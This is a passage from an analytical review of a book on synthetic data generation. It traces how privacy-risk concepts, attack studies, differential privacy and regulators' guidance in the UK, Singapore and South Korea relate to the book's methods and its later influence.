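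Hintze expected synthetic output to fall outside most definitions of personal information, so that an organization could publish it or use it for any purpose, provided the data is not about an actual individual. OpenMined's *Of Legal Tangles and Synthetic Datasets Part 4* likewise treats synthetic data as exempt from HIPAA on the assumption that it was synthesized safely. A record from an overfitted model may well be about an actual individual, so the legal argument cannot replace the privacy test.

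The chapter's last legal section covers a 2014 opinion of the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities. The opinion proposed judging anonymized data by whether anyone can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about someone. Singling out and linking are close to identity disclosure. The inference criterion is much harder to meet, since the synthetic Japanese incomes would fail it even though they identify nobody. Read literally, it rules out most data worth analyzing. El Emam had co-written a critical appraisal of the opinion well before the book.

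Chapter 7 has headings on motivated intruder tests, in which testers act as the adversary and try to identify people, and on privacy assurance as certification. El Emam's laboratory has since spun off a privacy assurance company, Woodway Assurance. The company offers automated risk assessments of synthetic and de-identified data, according to Pilgram's slide presentation from the laboratory, *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*.

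### The change of terms in 2022

By February 2022 El Emam's company, which Aetion had just bought, was describing privacy risk in different terms. Aetion's blog post *Re-identification* (2022) calls re-identification the wrong criterion for synthetic data, because a record generated by a model is not really about a specific person. It names two other risks. Attribution disclosure occurs if a synthetic record matches a real person and the match reveals something new about them. Membership disclosure occurs if an adversary learns that someone's record was in the training data. If everyone in that data has a certain disease, the adversary then knows that this person has it.

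Attribution disclosure is almost the same as the 2020 concept of meaningful identity disclosure, which combined a match with an information gain. The argument for dropping the old name is also weaker than the group's earlier position. El Emam, Mosquera and Bass had rejected the view that fully synthetic data carries no risk of identity disclosure, on the grounds that a generator can overfit.

Membership disclosure is a more substantial addition, since it appears in none of chapter 6's headings. But it was not new to the group in 2022, as the November 2020 paper had already recommended testing for it alongside meaningful identity disclosure.

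### Evidence from privacy attacks

Other researchers doubted that such tests could show synthetic data was safe. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, measured how much privacy people gain when an organization publishes synthetic data instead of the real records, and compared this with older anonymization techniques. Across a wide range of generators, people with unusual records often remained exposed. It was hard to predict who would be protected, and adding differential privacy made the data less useful. They concluded that synthetic data is "far from the holy grail of privacy-preserving data publishing." Their results are a particular problem for the 2020 model because it relies on an average, which can hide a few badly exposed patients.

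Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) showed in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* that a dataset can pass the privacy checks many synthetic data companies use and still leak private information. A typical check measures how close the synthetic records are to the training records, and the dataset passes if they are no closer than real records that the generator never saw. With access to one trained generator and the check results, Ganev and De Cristofaro reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data. They did this with five kinds of generator, none of them sequential trees. They also list Replica Analytics among the companies that filtered out overly similar records and did not offer differential privacy.

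The attack does not directly refute the 2020 risk figures. El Emam, Mosquera and Bass measured more than similarity, and they assumed that an adversary would see only the synthetic data while the data's owner kept the generator. A hospital that publishes a single file meets that assumption. But at the conference with Hintze, El Emam looked forward to an exchange where customers would choose a generator and produce data on demand. The 2020 figures don't cover that arrangement, which would give an adversary much more to work with. Ganev and De Cristofaro also warn that releasing more datasets leaks more information. Their warning is in tension with the advice to publish ten synthetic datasets so that analysts can calculate their uncertainty correctly.

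### The expert consensus of 2025

El Emam's group then helped organize a panel that tried to settle how to test privacy. For *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (2025), Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues invited 20 specialists, and 13 took part. Most of the candidates came from the editorial board of one privacy journal and the committees of one conference. The organizers reviewed existing metrics, turned their conclusions into statements, and had the panelists rate each one anonymously from 1 to 5. After each round, the panelists saw how the others had voted and could change their ratings. Voting stopped after three rounds, when the answers had stabilized. The panel agreed with 10 of the 11 final statements.

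Like Ganev and De Cristofaro before it, the panel rejected similarity to real records as a measure of privacy on its own, though partly for other reasons. A synthetic record may resemble a real one that nobody could identify, or have the same quasi-identifiers but entirely different sensitive values. The panel preferred to measure membership disclosure and attribute disclosure.

Its version of attribute disclosure addresses the difficulty over inference by testing whether a person's presence in the data used to train the generator makes them easier to predict. The tester trains a model on the synthetic data to predict a sensitive variable, such as a diagnosis, and compares its accuracy for people who were in the generator's training data with its accuracy for similar people who were not. If the two are equal, the adversary has learned only about the population. If the AUROC is 0.9 for those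 in the data and 0.6 for the others, being in the data has probably exposed people. A gap between 0.4 and 0.1 is just as large but harmless, because both predictions are worse than guessing.

For membership disclosure, the panel wanted testers to report how much better an adversary does than someone guessing. It also criticized an inconsistency common among researchers, who warn that finding someone in an HIV dataset would reveal their infection but then run the test only on people with HIV, whose diagnosis the adversary already knows.

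The panel only partly answered Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso. It advised against choosing in advance which "vulnerable" people to test, as they had done, because someone with a rare combination of age and address may have an ordinary diagnosis. It recommended calculating the risk for every record instead. That is sensible, but it does not refute their finding that some outliers were exposed, and a tester who published only the average risk would still hide those outliers.

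The sharpest disagreement with the critics was over differential privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro want companies to use it at every stage, including any privacy checks on the real data. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. The probability can rise by about 11% when ε is 0.1, but it can become about 22,000 times higher when ε is 10, which is almost no guarantee. Actual applications have used values from 0.1 to more than 18. The panel concluded that ε is not an adequate measure of privacy unless it is close to 0, and that at higher values differentially private data needs the same tests as any other synthetic data.

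Differential privacy with a large ε gives only a weak guarantee, although this does not show that the data leaks. Testing can reveal a leak but cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* notes that differential privacy, unlike testing, does not depend on assumptions about how an attacker will behave.

The panel could not agree on a threshold for membership disclosure, and the organizers dropped their proposed thresholds for attribute disclosure for lack of evidence. Pilgram and colleagues write that no available measure of identity disclosure is meaningful for synthetic data, a judgment that seems to cover the 2020 model. This conclusion went against the earlier work of El Emam, who helped design the study, voted on the panel and owned shares in Aetion. None of the critics from the two attack studies was on the panel.

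Others still measure identity disclosure. In *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (2024), Raab, Nowok and Dibben added measures of identity and attribute disclosure to synthpop, a free software package for generating synthetic data. Yu's *Synthetic Data Disclosure Risk Assessment*, a review for Statistics Canada, lists identity, attribute and membership disclosure as the risks to consider.

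### When regulators treat synthetic data as personal

Pilgram, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data*, found only three privacy regulators with published guidelines on synthetic data: those of the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Korea. El Emam co-wrote the paper, as did an employee of the Singapore regulator. All three regulators regard training a generator on personal records as processing personal data. They accept that the output can be non-personal if the remaining risk is very low, but none has settled which tests and limits prove that the risk is low enough. South Korea's regulator suggests that a panel of at least three experts decide. *An assessment of synthetic data generation, use and disclosure* (2025) found no court precedents on synthetic data.

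The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published its guidance in 2023. An organization needs a lawful basis to train the generator, though this does not have to be consent, and the purpose matters. Pilgram and colleagues think a body that holds public health data could very likely use it to make synthetic data for researchers to try out their analyses. Using the same data to make synthetic data for marketing would probably count as a new purpose and need its own justification.

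The Office states that synthetic data "does not inherently provide output privacy." An organization has to assess whether anyone could infer the original personal information from the synthetic data by any means they are reasonably likely to use, including singling people out. It may treat the data as non-personal only if that risk is very low. Otherwise, data protection law still applies. The guidance does not bind organizations as a statute does, but the Office can refer to it in enforcement action.

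## How practitioners, researchers and regulators have used the book

Hanbit Media published a Korean translation within a year of the original, in January 2021, as *머신러닝을 위한 실전 데이터셋* (*Practical Datasets for Machine Learning*). Only the subtitle mentions privacy. There appears to be no second English edition.

Public reactions are scarce, and there appears to be no independent full-length review. The Living Library, a website that collects material on innovation in governance, reposted O'Reilly's description without adding a judgment. In April 2026 the Polish bookseller Helion still had no ratings for the O'Reilly title, though one shop's lack of ratings is weak evidence of what readers thought. The people who drew on the book are a better guide to its influence.

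### OpenMined's series on the law

OpenMined, a nonprofit that promotes privacy technology, lists the book as a reference in its post on the GDPR, the third in a series on synthetic data and the law. The first post probably draws on the book too, because it explains the same types of disclosure as chapter 6, in the same order, and then turns to meaningful disclosure. OpenMined has no apparent connection to the authors.

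OpenMined illustrates these types with a woman called Yo-won. An adversary knows that she was born in 1975 and that her record is in a medical dataset. The dataset hides birth years, so the adversary cannot tell which of three women she is. But all three have breast cancer, so the adversary learns her diagnosis. OpenMined relies on cultural norms to determine which of these inferences are harmful. The 2025 expert panel suggested a more helpful test, which is whether her presence in the training data made her diagnosis easier to predict.

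The third post also takes the legal argument too far. OpenMined calls synthesis a "win-win solution" because the organization gets usable data and the people it describes get privacy, so their interests align. But the GDPR's legitimate-interests test also depends on why the organization wants the data. If a hospital synthesizes its records to help an advertiser, its interests don't align with its patients' just because the output is synthetic.

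OpenMined's *Of Legal Tangles and Synthetic Datasets Part 2* is more cautious about ordinary synthetic data and favors combining it with differential privacy. However, it wrongly says that even a minuscule probability of identification would prohibit a release under HIPAA. HIPAA allows a release if a qualified expert determines that the risk is very small. The post also describes an experiment in which researchers extracted secrets with a 42% success rate, which it calls low. A hospital that relied on part 2 might release no data, even though part 4 treats safely synthesized data as exempt from HIPAA.

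### Singapore's official guide

The clearest official use of the book is by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the country's privacy law. In July 2024, the PDPC adapted one of the book's diagrams for its *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation*. It kept the diagram when it revised the *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) in July 2026.

The original is probably the first diagram in the book's opening chapter, *Introducing Synthetic Data Generation*, which shows an analyst fitting a model to real data and then generating new data from it. In PDPC's version, the real data is a table of heights and weights, with two visible rows: 1.61 m and 53 kg, and 1.72 m and 60 kg. The synthetic table shows 1.50 m and 45 kg, and 1.80 m and 70 kg. The tables have no visible rows in common, but in both the taller person is heavier.

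The diagram explains synthesis well, but it describes a bad generator as accurately as a good one. A model that memorizes its training records also goes through a fitting step and a generating step. PDPC's choice of the diagram therefore shows that the book explains the process clearly, but it doesn't show whether the book's methods protect anyone. PDPC warns on the same page that synthetic data can leak information about people in the source data.

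The rest of the guide follows five steps, most of which have a counterpart in the book:

| Step | PDPC's main advice | Related material in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Know your data | Define the purpose, and set the acceptable risk and expected utility in advance | Chapter 2's framework for deciding whether to use synthesis |
| Prepare your data | Remove unnecessary variables and outliers, replace names and identity numbers, and document each variable | Chapter 7 on dates, geography and missing values |
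| Generate synthetic data | Choose a method that suits the data, then check the quality of the output | Chapters 3 to 5 |
| Assess re-identification risks | Simulate attacks, and generate the data again if the risk is too high | Chapter 6 on identity disclosure |
| Manage residual risks | Restrict access to the generator, sign contracts with recipients and review the risk periodically | A footnote in chapter 1 on the need for other governance |

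Removing outliers, as PDPC advises, protects the people whom Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso found most exposed. But it also removes rare cases, which El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff had criticized public datasets for lacking. If a project needs the outliers, PDPC tells organizations to keep them and add other safeguards.

PDPC also divides what the book calls utility into "fidelity", meaning statistical resemblance, and "utility", meaning how well the synthetic data works for a particular task. To measure utility, PDPC suggests testing models on real records that the organization held back. The book describes a similar test but reports no results from it.

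The guide includes six case studies. In one, contributed by Johnson & Johnson, outside researchers had not always found the company's anonymized health data useful and got much better analyses from synthetic data, which is consistent with the book's criticism of de-identification. In another, a pharmaceutical company looked at a synthetic copy of heart data before paying for the real records, and could later check the copy against them. The book has a similar example, in which a start-up's software is tested on synthetic trial data. However, companies or research agencies supplied most of the cases, and none of the six includes a measured result.

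### How independent is Singapore's guide?

PDPC is independent of El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff, but El Emam wrote two sections of the annexes to its guide, one on sequential trees and one on measuring privacy risk. The guide cites the book only twice, once as the source of the diagram and once in El Emam's section on trees. Four of the five references at the end of the privacy section are to papers by El Emam's group. A PDPC employee has also co-written a paper with El Emam.

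El Emam's privacy section does not reflect his later work. It uses the November 2020 risk model to calculate attribution disclosure and gives 0.09 as a commonly used acceptable value. For membership disclosure, it gives a typical threshold of 0.2 on a scale that corrects for guessing, but the 2025 panel could not agree on such a threshold. In its paper, the panel also rejected the available measures of identity disclosure, and El Emam's section describes attribution disclosure as an extension of identity disclosure.

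PDPC is more cautious in the main text, where it says there is no universally accepted threshold. It also warns that the 0.09 limit comes from de-identified data, for which testers calculate the risk very differently.

### Talks and research

El Emam has often cited the book in talks. These include *Practical Considerations for Synthetic Data Generation*, a November 2021 webinar for the Sentinel Initiative, through which the US Food and Drug Administration monitors the safety of medical products, and *A Gentle Introduction to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), given in Seoul at a meeting of the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities. In his Seoul slides, he wrote that organizations could use and share synthetic data with "reduced (minimal?) obligations," which is more hesitant than the book's argument that privacy regulations do not apply to synthetic data.

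Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, interviewed El Emam for the podcast episode *Real or fake?*. The episode page identifies him as a professor and as general manager of Replica Analytics, so listeners could take his commercial interest into account. The interview is evidence of his standing with public bodies, but it is not an independent assessment of the book.

Singapore's guide draws more on the group's journal articles than on the book. It cites six of the articles, on subjects including utility measures, sequential trees and membership disclosure. This is sensible because the articles report experiments in enough detail for others to challenge them, whereas the book mostly demonstrates its methods on a few datasets.

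In the uses described here, later writers borrowed material from the book without testing its methods. OpenMined used its legal explanations and PDPC reused a picture from it, but neither generated data with the book's methods to see whether the results were accurate or private. The evidence on accuracy and privacy comes from experiments by the authors' group and by its critics.

### The book beside later guides

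GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, publishes an online *Reading Guide* that takes beginners from the basic concepts through generation methods and quality evaluation to real deployments. It directs practitioners to privacy-preserving synthesis and language models. The beginners' route is close to the book's, and this introductory material is the part of the book that has aged best. In chapter 5, the authors call the book an introductory text and leave out more advanced techniques.

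Simple methods remain in use. In PDPC's guide, GovTech recommends copulas as fast, easy to interpret and much less prone to overfitting than neural networks. The research agency A*STAR describes an extension that fits the data again within subsets, such as age groups, which helps it pick up patterns that hold only for some records. Readers who have learned to fit distributions from the book can follow both methods.

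The book's decision framework is also still useful. PDPC lists the main alternatives to synthetic data in a one-page table, but the book's chapter 2 would be more helpful to a reader who has to choose among them.

The book is most dated on generators. NVIDIA, which had worked with O'Reilly on El Emam's shorter report in 2020, contributed a section to PDPC's guide on making tables with a language model. The procedure has four steps:

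1. Software finds names, addresses and other identifying details in the real table and replaces them with invented ones.
2. A language model trains further on the altered table. The organization can add noise during training to obtain differential privacy.
3. The model writes new records.
4. Software attacks the output to look for leaks.

Without the noise, privacy depends on the first and last steps. Replacing names does not stop the model from memorizing an unusual combination of age, job and diagnosis, so the attacks are very important.

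Privacy testing has changed even more. Much like the 2025 panel, A*STAR compares an attacker's guesses about people in the training data with guesses about people held back from it, and turns the gap into a risk score from 0 to 1. If the guesses are right for 60% of the people in the training data and 50% of the others, the gap is 10 percentage points. The largest gap possible would be 50 points, so the risk is 10 divided by 50, or 0.2. The tester also tries blind guessing. If that does better than the attacks, the test is flawed, and a low score is not evidence of low risk.

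Betterdata.ai, a company that makes synthetic data, contributed a way to estimate how much protection a generator provides in practice. The tester picks the most unusual records and gives each a 50% chance of being left out of the training data. An attacker then guesses from the synthetic data which of these records the generator used. Random guessing would be right half the time. Under differential privacy, ignoring the small allowance for failure, the best possible attacker is right with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is about 73% when ε is 1. If the attacker does better than that over many records, the true ε is probably above 1. The test gives only a lower bound on ε, because a better attack might succeed more often.

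The newer guides don't settle on one procedure either. GovTech suggests aiming attacks at people with rare values to measure the worst case, but the 2025 panel advised against choosing vulnerable people in advance. Both agree that similarity to real records is not enough on its own. GovTech uses similarity only as a first check, and cites a later paper that Ganev co-wrote.

PDPC's guide is hardly more helpful than the book on the important question of how many synthetic datasets to release. PDPC cites the 2024 replicability study by El Emam's group in a footnote about performance measures, but its five steps omit the study's advice to release ten.
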